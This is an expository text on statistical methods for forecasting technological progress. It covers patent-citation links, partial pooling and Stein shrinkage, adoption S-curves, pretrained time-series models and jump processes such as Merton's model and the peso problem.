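If this delayed correlation is 0.6, B's latest shock reduces the uncertainty about A's next change by 20%, without any assumption about B's future. However, this helps only for the length of the delay. Over ten years, the variance of A's total shock falls by less than 4%, because nine of the ten yearly shocks to A depend on shocks to B that have not happened yet.

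Patents provide some evidence that growth in one field leads growth in others. In *Innovation network* (2016), Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr used 1.8 million American patents to measure how much patents in each field cited those in other fields between 1975 and 1994. Growth in the fields that a field relied on helped to predict its own patenting after 1995. For example, chemical coatings and nuclear and X-ray technology had similar rates of patenting in 1975–1984, but the main field that coatings drew on then grew much faster than the main field that nuclear and X-ray technology drew on. In the decade after 1995, coatings grew twice as fast as nuclear and X-ray technology.

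Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, tested forecasts of this kind on a larger scale. They sorted 9.83 million American patents, granted between 1836 and 2017, into about 650 fields, and measured each field's dependence on another by the share of its citations that went to the other. Fields that cited fast-growing fields tended to grow fast too. When they redirected the citations at random 1,000 times, this relationship disappeared. An event that sped up all fields equally could not have produced it, because they compared fields over the same period.

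Their model can be written as

growth of a field = own term + β × (average growth of the fields it cites),

where the average is weighted by citations and includes the field's citations to itself. They estimated β at 0.85 for growth over one year and 0.94 over ten. A value above 1 would imply explosive growth.

Pichler and colleagues fitted the model to data up to 2002 and forecast the number of patents in each field for every year from 2003 to 2017. They made one set of forecasts using the actual later growth of the cited fields and another using only information available in 2002. They then compared the errors with those of standard time-series models that used only each field's own history.

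| Result compared with the time-series models | Later growth of cited fields known | Only information up to 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reduction in error, as a share of actual patents | 28 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
| Fields with a lower average error | 86% | 63% |
| Fields with a significantly lower error | 69% | 41% |
| Fields with a significantly higher error | 6% | 18% |

The forecasts that used later growth are conditional forecasts, so they benefit from any event that affected many fields at once, such as a recession. The forecasts from 2002 are a fairer test, but they rely on the estimated long-run growth of the linked fields rather than on those fields' latest shocks. They therefore support the idea that links between fields are informative, without measuring how long a shock takes to travel from one field to another.

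Some of the improvement may be unrelated to the links. Pichler and colleagues followed chains of citations for only three steps, because this had worked best for 1988–2002. Cutting the chains short also lowers the forecast growth over ten years to roughly a fifth of what the full model would imply if all fields had similar own terms, so the forecasts might have done well partly because they were low. Repeating them with randomly redirected citations would show how much the real links contributed.

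The study also used the most recent patent classification, which a forecaster in 2002 would not have had, and its fixed list of fields leaves out new ones that emerge. Citations are an imperfect measure of dependence, because patent law and examination procedures affect them. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (2023) instead measures the links from the text of 6.5 million patent abstracts. A cost forecaster would also need to know how patenting translates into lower costs, which Pichler and colleagues leave open, because a field can produce more patents without its products becoming cheaper.

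Advances in one field can matter a great deal to neighbouring fields but rarely affect very distant ones, according to Kerr (2016) in *innovation network*.

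## Borrowing strength from unrelated technologies

Records of other technologies can improve an estimate of one technology's drift, even when the technologies' shocks are independent, because they show which drifts are common. A forecaster who has seen five years of rapid progress in a new type of battery can check how often other technologies, including ones unrelated to batteries, keep improving that fast. Statisticians call this borrowing strength, a phrase that Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, credits to John Tukey.

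### Partial pooling

The forecaster has to assume that the technologies are exchangeable, meaning that, before seeing any price records, the forecaster would make the same predictions if someone shuffled the technologies' names. Exchangeable technologies can have very different drifts, for different reasons, as long as the forecaster does not know in advance which will be fast. The forecaster can then reasonably treat the drifts as random draws from one population. Computer chips and milk are not exchangeable to anyone who knows what they are, but two unfamiliar industrial chemicals may be.

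At one extreme, the forecaster can ignore the population and rely on the technology's own record. At the other, every technology gets the same value, as with Farmer and Lafond's autocorrelation parameter. Partial pooling is a compromise:

pooled estimate = M + w × (own average − M), where w = A / (A + σ²/m).

M is the average improvement rate in the population, A is the variance of the true rates around it, and σ²/m is the variance of the error in an average of m yearly changes. The improvement rate is the drift of the cost with its sign reversed, so a rate of 20% means the logarithm of the cost falls by 0.20 a year.

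Suppose that a technology's improvement rate averaged 20% over five years with a volatility of 0.15, while other technologies average 8% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The error variance is 0.0225/5 = 0.0045 and the population variance is 0.05² = 0.0025, so w is 0.0025/0.0070, or 0.36. The pooled estimate is about 12.3%, much lower than 20%, because the five-year average has a standard error of 6.7 points, which is larger than the standard deviation across technologies, so much of the technology's apparent lead is probably luck.

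With these numbers w simplifies to m/(m + 9), so the population counts for as much as nine years of the technology's own data. If the technology keeps averaging 20%, its own record gradually takes over:

| Years of data | Weight on own record | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 36% | 12.3% |
| 9 | 50% | 14.0% |
| 20 | 69% | 16.3% |
| 40 | 82% | 17.8% |

The five-year record alone implies that the price will fall to 14% of its present level in ten years, but the pooled estimate implies 29%. Pooling also reduces the standard error of the drift from 6.7 to 4.0 points. If the volatility is known, this reduces the ratio of the top to the bottom of the ten-year forecast's 95% range from 25 to 11.

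In practice the forecaster also has to estimate M and A from the other records, an approach called empirical Bayes. Each estimated rate contains some error, so the estimates vary more than the true rates. If the other records are 15 years long and equally volatile, a true spread of 5 points produces estimates with a spread of about 6.3 points. The forecaster should subtract the variance added by this error before calculating the weight.

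Pooling, like the car insurer's method, works best when the shocks are independent. With 50 such records from the same 15 years, the standard error of M is 0.9 points if the shocks are independent, but about 2.9 points if every pair has a correlation of 0.5.

### Stein's paradox

Stein (1956) proved in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean* that partial pooling can reduce total error even when the technologies do not resemble each other.

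Suppose that someone measures k unrelated quantities, each with an independent, normally distributed error of variance 1. Using the measurements as estimates gives an expected total squared error of k. If k is at least three, there is a way of moving the estimates towards arbitrary fixed points that makes the expected total smaller, whatever the true values are. Willard James and Stein later published a simple formula for this kind of shrinkage:

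estimate = p + (1 − (k−2)/S) × (measurement − p).

Here p is the fixed point for each quantity, and S is the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and their fixed points. The formula works because random errors tend to push measurements away from any fixed point, and with several measurements we can use S to estimate roughly how far. If the fixed points equal the true values, the expected total squared error is only 2.

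Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried shrinkage on the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 attempts each. They moved each player's average towards the group's, keeping 21% of the distance between the two. When they compared the estimates with the players' results for the rest of the season, shrinkage had reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 (on a scale that equalises the variances) and improved 15 of the 18 estimates. Shrinking towards the group's own average requires at least four quantities.

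In 1977, Efron and Morris added an unrelated quantity, the percentage of foreign cars in Chicago, to the problem of estimating baseball players' batting averages, and shrinkage still lowered the expected total error. In *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, Vassend, Sober and Fitelson point out that the estimate depends on whether the statistician counts foreign or domestic cars. If 40% of the cars in a sample are foreign, shrinkage moves this figure down towards the batting averages, at around 27%. If the statistician counts domestic cars instead, it moves their 60% share down too. The two estimates then add up to less than 100%, which shows that the batting averages are not evidence about cars.

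The theorem also doesn't guarantee a better estimate of any single quantity. Stein noted that someone who wants to estimate only one quantity gains nothing from the others, and that a lower total error must come with larger errors for some quantities. In the baseball problem, the expected squared error for one player could be as much as 4.6 times what it would be without shrinkage. Efron and Morris reduced this to about 1.5 times by limiting how far any estimate could move, while keeping 80% of the overall benefit.

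Shrinkage does the most harm to estimates for exceptional cases. Roberto Clemente, already known as an unusually good hitter, began the season with an average of .400. Shrinkage lowered the estimate to .290, but he hit .346 for the rest of the season. A forecaster who had shrunk the early improvement rate of transistors towards that of ordinary manufactured goods would similarly have underestimated their progress.

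An agency that funds 50 unrelated research programmes and wants a small total error across them can justify shrinkage by Stein's theorem alone. An investor interested only in batteries must assume that the technologies are exchangeable, in which case the pooled estimate is more accurate on average for technologies like batteries. Even the agency gains little if the true rates of progress are far apart. With five years of data per programme and a volatility of 0.15, shrinking towards the true average rate cuts the expected total squared error by more than 60% if the spread of true rates is 5 percentage points, but by only about 2% if it is 50.

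Technology records differ in length and volatility, so their errors have unequal variances. Efron and Morris extended the method to such cases, using rates of the parasitic infection toxoplasmosis in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate had the least precise data, and shrinkage moved it from first to 12th. The second-ranked city, whose data were much more precise, became first. A ranking of the fastest-improving technologies would probably change in the same way, since short, volatile records often produce extreme averages.

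### Shared parameters in adoption curves

Wagenvoort and colleagues tested a form of pooling on data about the adoption, not the cost or performance, of 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones. They started with 1,362 data series and kept technologies that had reached at least 80% of their estimated final level (Wagenvoort, 2026, *A brief exploration of S-curves*). They also removed series highly correlated with others, which makes the remaining ones closer to independent evidence.

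Adoption typically follows an S-curve, with slow growth at first, then rapid growth, then saturation. Their model is

level of adoption = L / [1 + exp(−βk(t − t₀))]^(1/β),

plus random shocks. Each technology has its own final level L, initial growth rate k, timing t₀ and volatility. All 120 share the shape parameter β, which is 2/3, and an autocorrelation parameter of 0.8. The growth rates and volatilities across the whole sample also provide a starting range for each technology, which its own data then narrow. After rescaling for differences in size, speed and timing, a single curve explains 93% of the variance.

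In hindcasts that began when a technology had reached 5% of its final level, the median forecast was typically within a factor of two of the outcome, in some cases for horizons of up to a century. At that stage, only 68 of the technologies had the five data points the method required. The shared curve was more accurate at every horizon than the logistic curve, which has a β of 1. The Gompertz curve, another common choice, gave forecasts that were systematically too low. The upper ends of the forecast ranges were somewhat too low, so Wagenvoort and colleagues widened the ranges. Leaving out any one technology barely changed the amount of widening.

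These results suggest that technologies share parameters, but the test was favourable. Wagenvoort and colleagues chose β and the autocorrelation using complete records, including the years the hindcasts were meant to predict, and their sample includes only technologies that succeeded. Comparing three curves does not show how much the borrowed growth rates contributed. The results also may not apply to costs, because adoption slows as a market fills up and changes in cost need not slow in the same way.

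Borrowed parameters also leave a lot of uncertainty about a technology that is far from saturation. Wagenvoort's thesis gives a 90% range of 13 to 470 petawatt-hours for solar power in 2050, so the top of the range is 36 times the bottom. In the working paper, the top is 16 times the bottom.

The sample also gives a reason to doubt exchangeability, since growth rates rose roughly exponentially with the date of a technology's first observation. Selection may explain part of this, because slow new technologies have not had time to mature. But if the trend is real, pooling a new technology with canals will make its forecast growth too slow.

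### Predicting improvement rates from patents

A forecaster who knows something relevant about a technology can pool it with similar ones or adjust the population average to suit it. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) used patents to make such an adjustment. They sorted about five million US patents into 1,757 technological domains and estimated how fast each domain improves, although most of the domains had no performance data.

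Their formula uses the average centrality of a domain's patents, which measures how often those patents lie on the citation chains that connect other patents. They fitted it to 30 technologies with measured improvement rates. Domains with central patents tend to improve faster, perhaps because they benefit more from advances elsewhere. In earlier work on the same 30 technologies, a closely related measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate.

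If this predictor had a correlation of 0.8 with the rate itself, it would reduce the unexplained spread in the battery example from 5 points to 3. The population would then count for as much as 25 years of data instead of nine. If patents predicted an improvement rate of 15%, five years of data averaging 20% would raise the estimate only to 15.8%.

The estimated rates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical skin treatments, such as hair removal, to 228.8% for software that manages computer networks. Most are untested predictions, since the 30 measured technologies cover less than 15% of patents. Researchers chose centrality after comparing several patent measures on those same technologies, so the correlation would probably be weaker for new ones. The highest estimates are the hardest to check because they are mainly for software, for which Singh and colleagues note that long-run measurements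 of performance hardly exist.

### One model for many unrelated series

Modern forecasting software often fits a single model to thousands of series at once. In *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020) call this a global method, and call fitting a separate model to each series a local method. They proved that a single function can reproduce any set of local forecasts, even if the series have nothing in common. The function takes a series' history as its input, so it can give different forecasts for different histories.

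Partial pooling is a simple example. With five years of data and the numbers used earlier, the pooled improvement rate is

0.051 + 0.071 × (sum of the last five yearly improvements).

These two coefficients apply to every technology in the population, but the forecasts still differ. A technology that has averaged 20% gets a forecast of 12.3%, and one that has averaged 2% gets 5.9%.

The proof shows that a suitable global model exists, but not that a computer can find it from limited data. Montero-Manso and Hyndman still expect good results because local methods estimate new parameters for every series, which makes them more likely to fit noise. On 617 monthly series covering economics, demographics and other subjects, a global model with 25 coefficients was more accurate than leading local methods, one of which used about 1,600 parameters.

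To test whether similarity explained such results, they randomly split a larger set of monthly series into ten groups and fitted a separate global model to each. The series within a random group are no more alike than those in the full set, but the forecasts improved because ten models can represent more patterns than one. Similarity was therefore not the main reason the global models did well.

Pooling did not always help, however. When Montero-Manso and Hyndman combined 100,000 series, recorded at intervals from hourly to yearly, simple global models did worse than local ones. A neural network did better than all the local methods once it received each series' frequency and other characteristics. Information about a technology's patents helps in a similar way. But technology forecasters have far fewer series, usually dozens, and need to forecast much further ahead.

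### Pretrained models and leaked test data

Time-series foundation models take this approach further. Developers train them on large datasets from many fields, and users apply them to new series without refitting. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tested six of these models and seven simpler methods on data from 2026, after the models' release. The pretrained models were the most accurate in five of seven groups of series, covering Wikipedia traffic, weather and air quality. A classical method ranked first for electricity, though not by a statistically significant margin. No method detectably beat a naive forecast for exchange rates.

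The pretrained models' largest gain over classical methods was a 28% reduction in error on weekly Wikipedia traffic. Wikipedia traffic makes up most of the training data for Google's TimesFM, which clearly beat Amazon's Chronos models on Wikipedia series but had almost no lead elsewhere. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that familiarity with a domain probably explains part of the advantage, which makes the results weaker evidence that models can learn from unrelated domains. The pretrained models were also overconfident, and the worst model's 80% ranges contained only about 71% of outcomes.

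Tests on older data can also be unreliable because the training data may include the answers. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes two cases, in which the training data include either the test series itself or correlated series from the same period. In the second case, a model can appear to have learned general patterns when it has learned about shared shocks, which a forecaster could not have known in advance. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, cite an experiment in which such correlated series changed a small model's error by about 12% on average.

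Yang and colleagues tested whether a model forecasts a series better when that series was in its training data. They compared Chronos's forecasts for American rain gauges in its training data with its forecasts, over the same years, for nearby gauges that were not. The forecasts for the gauges in the training data were no better. After adjusting for differences in how hard the gauges were to forecast, they put an upper limit of about 5% on the advantage. In a second experiment, they added copies of series to the training data of several models. Most models needed between 8 and 80 exposures to a series before their forecasts for it measurably improved, whereas Chronos was probably trained on each day of the rain records about once. Leakage therefore seems unlikely to explain large gains on data like these, but models trained on the same series many times could still benefit.

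### Which technologies belong in the pool

The main objection to pooling is that the answer depends on which technologies the forecaster includes. Suppose that the new battery could reasonably belong with a group of electronic technologies that average 30% a year with a spread of 10 points. The same five years of data then give very different estimates:

| Pool | Average | Spread | Equivalent years of data | Pooled estimate |
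|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original technologies | 8% | 5 points | 9 | 12.3% |
| Electronic technologies | 30% | 10 points | 2.25 | 23.1% |
| Equal numbers of both | 19% | 13.5 points | 1.2 | 19.8% |

The original pool implies that the price will be 29% of its present level after ten years, while the electronic pool implies 10%. Combining the pools avoids having to choose between them, but the technologies in the combined pool vary so much that they add little information to the battery's own record.

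Efron describes the same problem in a study that compared brain scans of dyslexic and other children at 15,443 locations. A standard test applied to all the locations together gave 198 significant differences, but applying it separately to the front and back halves of the brain gave 281 in the front and none in the back. The division into halves was arbitrary, and Efron does not say which analysis was right. In *Rejoinder*, he calls it a leap of faith to assume that indirect evidence is relevant and accurate.

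The choice of pool matters less as the technology's own record grows. After 40 years averaging 20%, the original and electronic pools would give 17.8% and 20.5%, so the gap between them shrinks from nearly 11 percentage points to less than 3. But forecasters need pooling most when the record is short. They can use hindcasts to see which pools would have worked for past technologies. With only a few dozen records and many possible pools, though, some will do well by chance. Choosing the pool before seeing the new technology's results at least keeps forecasters from picking the one that gives the answer they prefer. The choice is harder still when they are estimating how often jumps occur or deciding which technologies resemble AI.

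Selection can bias every available pool in the same direction. Most databases, like Farmer and Lafond's sample, favour technologies that kept improving, so their average rate of improvement is probably too high for a new technology. In the original example, the population average has a weight of 64%, so if it is 3 points too high, the pooled estimate is 1.9 points too high. Adding more technologies from the same databases would not correct this bias.

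## How jump frequency and jump size limit forecasts

If progress comes in jumps, a forecast can be poor even when the forecaster knows every parameter exactly, because the number and size of jumps before the forecast date are still unknown. Pooling many records can improve the estimates of a technology's parameters, but it doesn't remove this uncertainty. How much the uncertainty matters depends mainly on the expected number of jumps, λt.

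Measuring progress by the fall in the natural logarithm of cost makes improvements positive numbers. One unit of progress then lowers cost by 63%.

### The mean and variance of a jump process

Suppose that progress follows a compound Poisson process with intensity λ, and write J for the size of a jump and E for an expected value. Divide t years into very short intervals of length h. Each interval has a probability λh of containing a jump, and the chance of two jumps is negligible. The expected change in an interval is therefore λh × E[J], and the expected squared change is λh × E[J²]. The variance is the expected square minus the square of the mean, but the squared mean is proportional to h² and vanishes as the intervals shrink. The intervals are independent, so their means and variances add:

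expected progress = λt × E[J]

variance of progress = λt × E[J²].

The chance of no jump in the whole period is e^(−λt), the Poisson probability for k = 0.

The variance depends on the average squared jump, so progress is uncertain even if every jump has the same size. Let c be the standard deviation of jump sizes divided by their mean. Then E[J²] equals (1 + c²) × E[J]², and dividing the standard deviation of progress by its expected value gives

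relative standard deviation = √[(1 + c²) / (λt)].

The 1 comes from uncertainty about the number of jumps, and c² comes from uncertainty about their sizes. The average jump size cancels out. If all jumps are the same size, the standard deviation is 10% of expected progress when 100 jumps are expected. The number of expected jumps required rises to 200 if jump sizes follow an exponential distribution, which has a c of 1, and to 1,000 if c is 3.

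Two processes with the same variance can still differ in how often extreme outcomes happen. Excess kurtosis measures this. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, minus 3, which makes it zero for a normal distribution. For a compound Poisson process,

excess kurtosis = E[J⁴] / (λt × E[J²]²).

This equals 1/(λt) for equal jumps and 6/(λt) for exponentially distributed ones.

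### Three technologies with the same expected progress

Three hypothetical technologies are each expected to make 1.0 units of progress in ten years. On average, the first has ten small jumps a year, the second has one large jump every five years, and the third has one enormous jump every fifty years.

| Over ten years | Frequent jumps | Occasional jumps | Rare jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump intensity (per year) | 10 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
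| Size of each jump | 0.01 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Price fall from one jump | 1% | 39% | 99.3% |
| Expected jump count | 100 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Expected progress | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.71 | 2.24 |
| Chance of no jump | almost zero | 13.5% | 82% |
| Excess kurtosis | 0.01 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Median progress | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 0.84 to 1.17 | 0 to 2.5 | 0 to 5 |

The price at the top of the range is only 1.4 times the price at the bottom for the technology with frequent jumps, but 12 times for the one with occasional jumps and 148 times for the one with rare jumps.

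The median forecast for the technology with rare jumps is no change, which is exactly right 82% of the time. When it is wrong, the actual price is at most 1/148 of the forecast price. The mean forecast, progress of 1.0, accounts for possible jumps but is never exactly right, because progress can only be 0, 5, 10 and so on. Which forecast is better depends on how much large errors matter. The median has the smaller expected absolute error, 1.0 compared with 1.64, while the mean has the smaller expected squared error, 5 compared with 6.

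A forecaster who uses a normal distribution with the correct mean and standard deviation also forecasts poorly. The resulting 90% range for the technology with rare jumps runs from −2.7 to 4.7. It includes a fifteenfold rise in price, which cannot happen in this model, and excludes the fall that a single jump would cause.

Processes with the same expected progress can also have different expected prices. The average price after ten years is 37% of today's with frequent jumps, 46% with occasional jumps and 82% with rare ones. When jumps are rare, the price usually hasn't changed after ten years, and a fall to almost zero lowers the average in dollars only slightly more than a fall to a very low price.

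Past accuracy is a poor guide to whether someone understands a technology that jumps in only 2% of years. A person who predicts no change every year will be right in 98% of years, and has a 55% chance of being right for thirty years in a row.

### When small jumps become a diffusion

As the expected number of jumps rises, the excess kurtosis falls towards zero and the distribution of total progress approaches a normal distribution, provided that the jump sizes have a finite variance. The distribution for the technology with frequent jumps is already close to normal. A diffusion with a drift of 0.1 a year and a volatility of 0.032 would give a range of 0.84 to 1.16 after ten years, almost the same as the exact range. Someone who sees the price only every few years could not tell the two processes apart.

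As jumps become smaller and more frequent, the path approaches Brownian motion with drift if the variance they add each year, λ × E[J²], stays fixed and a steady drift offsets any change in their average yearly total, λ × E[J]. If only the average total stays fixed, the variance disappears as the jumps shrink, and the path approaches a smooth trend.

Whether a technology's progress looks like jumps or a diffusion therefore depends on the forecast horizon. The expected number of jumps reaches 0.2 in about a week for the technology with frequent jumps, a year for the one with occasional jumps, and a decade for the one with rare jumps. Over those periods, each technology has an 82% chance of no change, and the distribution of its progress has an excess kurtosis of 5. The same prices might seem to fall suddenly to a factory manager who orders parts every week and steadily to a government planning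 ten years ahead. Relative to expected progress, the technology with frequent jumps is as predictable over ten years as the one with occasional jumps is over 500 years and the one with rare jumps is over 5,000.

### Adding many components

A technology that improves through many separate components can progress steadily even if each component improves in rare jumps. Suppose progress is the average of 100 independent components, each like the technology with rare jumps. A jump in one component raises the average by only 0.05, but the expected number of jumps across all components in ten years is 20. Expected progress is still 1.0, but the standard deviation falls from 2.24 to 0.22, and the chance of no progress is about one in 500 million.

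*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a large jump in overall AI capabilities is less likely than a jump on one research problem. When advances on different problems can substitute for each other, total progress is a sum of partly independent contributions, which reduces its variance. When progress requires solving all the problems, solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks. However, a breakthrough on the current bottleneck can still increase total progress a lot before another problem becomes the bottleneck.

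Averaging also works poorly when a few components dominate, as Gabaix (2011) showed for the economy in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*. Using his figure of 12% for a single firm's yearly volatility, a million firms of equal size with independent shocks would give total output a volatility of 12% divided by √1,000,000, or 0.012%. Actual fluctuations are around 1%, so economists usually attribute them to events that affect all firms at once.

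But firms are far from equal in size. For independent shocks of equal volatility, the general formula is

volatility of the total = volatility of one component × √(sum of the squared shares).

For American firms in 2008, the square root was 5.3%, the same as in an economy of about 356 equal firms. That implies a volatility of 0.63%, about 50 times the figure for a million equal firms. Gabaix also found that shocks specific to the 100 largest firms could explain about a third of the variation in American output growth. According to di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012), the same reasoning helps explain why smaller countries and those more open to trade have more volatile economies.

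The sizes of firms approximately follow a power law, in which the chance that a firm is larger than x is proportional to x^(−α). The tail exponent α determines how quickly the volatility of the total falls as the number of firms, N, grows. If α is above 2, volatility falls in proportion to 1/√N, so a thousand times as many firms reduce it by a factor of about 32. If α is 1.5, it falls in proportion to 1/N^(1/3), and the same increase reduces it by a factor of 10. If α is 1, which is close to the measured value for firms, it falls in proportion to 1/ln N, and going from a thousand firms to a million halves it.

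If jump sizes have a heavy tail with exponent α of 2 or less, E[J²] is infinite and the formula for the relative standard deviation no longer gives a finite answer. A few jumps account for much of the sum, so the forecast range narrows slowly as the expected number of jumps grows. Past jumps are also a poor guide to future ones, because a short record probably misses the largest jumps.

Whether jump sizes have heavy tails depends on the scale used. If the ratio of new to old performance follows a power law, a few breakthroughs multiply performance enormously, but the logarithm of the ratio follows an exponential distribution, which has a finite variance and a c of 1. Heavy tails are therefore much less of a problem for someone forecasting the logarithm of one technology's performance than for someone adding up the dollar value of many inventions.

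### Steady growth from rare good ideas

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) used this property to explain how a search for rare good ideas could produce steady growth. In the model, researchers draw ideas at random from a fixed probability distribution, and an idea is useful only if it is better than every earlier idea for the same product. An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), derives how often a new idea meets this condition.

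Any one of the first I ideas is equally likely to be the best, so the latest has a probability 1/I of beating all the others. The expected number of improvements is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/I ≈ ln I + 0.58.

A hundred ideas produce about five improvements, and a million produce about 14. For improvements to keep arriving at a constant rate, the total number of ideas has to grow exponentially. If it grows at a rate g, each product improves g times a year on average.

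Constant growth also requires improvements to stay the same size in proportion to current quality. Kortum proved that only a Pareto distribution, the standard power-law distribution, has this property. With a tail exponent of α, each improvement raises the logarithm of quality by 1/α on average, however advanced the product already is. The long-run growth rate is then

growth = g / α.

Suppose the total number of ideas grows by 5% a year and α is 10. Each product then improves once every 20 years on average, and its quality grows by 0.5% a year in the long run. It has a 61% chance of not improving in any given decade. Its expected progress over the decade is 0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so forecasts for one product are nearly useless. Average progress across 1,000 equally important products with independent discoveries has a standard deviation of only 0.003, or 6% of expected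 progress. Kortum assumed infinitely many products, which removes the randomness from the total.

The model explains why the number of patents by American inventors stayed roughly constant for decades while the number of researchers rose sharply. However, Kortum noted that econometric estimates of 1/α are generally below 0.1. With values that low, industrial research would account for only 10–20% of productivity growth.

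Growth in the model also depends on a continuing increase in research. *Innovation as a search process* shows that the frequency of improvements is proportional to the number of researchers and inversely proportional to current quality raised to the power α. If α is 10, a quality gain of about 7% halves the frequency, and restoring it takes twice as many researchers. But if the distribution itself improves, for instance because researchers learn from each advance where to look next, a constant number of researchers can maintain constant growth.

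Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, questioned whether steady growth requires ideas to come from a heavy-tailed distribution. The chance that the next idea beats the best of K earlier ones is about 1/K for any continuous distribution, but with thin tails the improvements shrink as a percentage of current quality. Jones showed that growth can still be steady if ideas are combinations of ingredients. N ingredients can form 2^N combinations, so if the number of ingredients grows exponentially and researchers evaluate every combination, the number of ideas grows fast enough to make up for the thin tails.

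In Kortum's model, a constant flow of large improvements drives growth, so progress in each product stays as unpredictable as before. In Jones's model, improvements become smaller and more numerous, so progress would increasingly follow a smooth trend. Jones cites rising numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications as evidence for this combinatorial model. This evidence is indirect, because a patent count measures the frequency of advances but not their size.

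### Merton's jump-diffusion

Many technologies probably improve both continually in small steps and occasionally in large ones. *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous* (Merton, 1976) introduced a model of this kind for share prices. The model uses Brownian motion for the small price changes caused by ordinary news, and a Poisson process for the random arrival of important news, which usually concerns one firm or industry and makes the price jump.

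Merton studied how jumps affect the trading of options, which give their holders the right to buy a share at a fixed price. In 1973, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had shown that an option's seller can cancel the risk by holding the right number of shares and continuously adjusting that number. This works if the share price can move only a little between adjustments. But the option's value is a curved function of the share price, so a jump changes the value of the option and the shares by different amounts before the seller can adjust.

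A seller who follows the Black–Scholes strategy therefore earns slightly more than expected most of the time and occasionally suffers a large loss. In the long run, the losses cancel the extra earnings. Merton emphasised that the seller's mistake is not underestimating volatility, because in general no finite volatility would have protected against the jump.

*Optimizing Venture Capital Investments in a Jump Diffusion Model* models the value of start-up companies with the same kind of process, in which the jumps are technological breakthroughs.

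For the cost of a technology, suppose that the diffusion part has a drift of 0.05 units of progress a year and a volatility of 0.10, and that a jump of 1.0 occurs once every 20 years on average. Then

average yearly progress = 0.05 + 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.10

yearly variance = 0.10² + 0.05 × 1.0² = 0.06.

The jumps contribute half of the average progress and five sixths of the variance, although 61% of decades contain no jump. The standard deviation of yearly progress is 0.245, more than twice what a forecaster would measure in a decade without a jump.

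### The peso problem

Economists call the danger of relying on such a quiet record the peso problem. Mexico had fixed the peso's exchange rate with the US dollar for more than 20 years, yet Mexican bank deposits paid much higher interest than American ones. Someone looking only at the exchange rate's history would have concluded that investors were making a persistent mistake. In 1976 Mexico abandoned the fixed rate, and the peso fell by 46%.

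If investors had seen a 5% chance each year of such a fall, they would have required about 2.3% a year in extra interest to cover the expected loss. There would still have been a 36% chance of no devaluation in 20 years. In that case, their forecasts would have erred in the same direction every year, even though their probability was correct.

Obstfeld (1987), in *Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior*, describes this as a problem of inference from small samples and credits the economist Kenneth Rogoff with first noticing it. In Obstfeld's model, a country's money supply has a small chance of a permanent jump in each period, but the researcher's data cover only periods without a jump. Investors' forecasts are correct on average over all possible histories, but they look biased in these data. They can even appear to have the wrong direction,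 because the possible jump makes investors expect the currency to fall, and when no jump comes they become less worried and the currency rises.

Krasker (1980) argued in *The 'peso problem' in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets* that a small chance of a large change can invalidate the standard tests of whether market forecasts are rational.

The same problem affects technology forecasts based on a single record. In the jump-diffusion with one jump every 20 years, a forecaster might have a ten-year record with no jump. Even if the forecaster estimates the diffusion part perfectly, the estimated drift is 0.05 a year, half the true average progress of 0.10, and the estimated volatility is 0.10 instead of 0.245. The 95% forecast range for the next ten years is then too low and too narrow, and it contains the outcome only about 61% of the time.

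Monthly data would not help a forecaster detect jumps if none occurred during the record, and might make the forecaster more confident in the wrong model. A longer record is more useful because the chance that it contains no jump falls from 61% over ten years to 22% over thirty. But if a technology averages one jump every 50 years, even a 30-year record has a 55% chance of containing none.

A record that contains a jump can instead overstate average progress. If the same ten-year record had included one jump, its average yearly progress would have been 0.15, 50% above the true average. For the technology with rare jumps of 5, a decade with one jump would suggest progress of 0.5 a year, five times the true average. Records of other technologies with similar jump intensities may show how typical a jump is.

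Good results in hindcasts do not rule out a peso problem, because narrow forecast ranges will look well calibrated if none of the tested periods contains a jump. Testing many technologies makes a sample without jumps less likely, but only if their jumps are independent.

### Jump intensities that change over time

A constant jump intensity makes the timing of the next jump as unpredictable as possible. If the intensity changes, the chance of no jump becomes

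e^(−average intensity × t),

where the average is over the forecast period and its future path is known. Someone who can predict the changes in intensity knows when a jump is more likely, though not exactly when it will happen.

Jumps may cluster because one breakthrough makes others easier. Suppose that a technology normally has a jump intensity of 0.1 a year, and that each jump adds 0.3, which then fades by 39% a year. In a quiet period, the chance of at least one jump in the next year is 9.5%. Immediately after a jump that ends a quiet period, the chance is 28.5%. If ten years then pass without another jump, it falls back to about 9.7%. Past jumps therefore help to predict jumps over the next year or two but are almost no help in predicting when a jump will happen ten years later.

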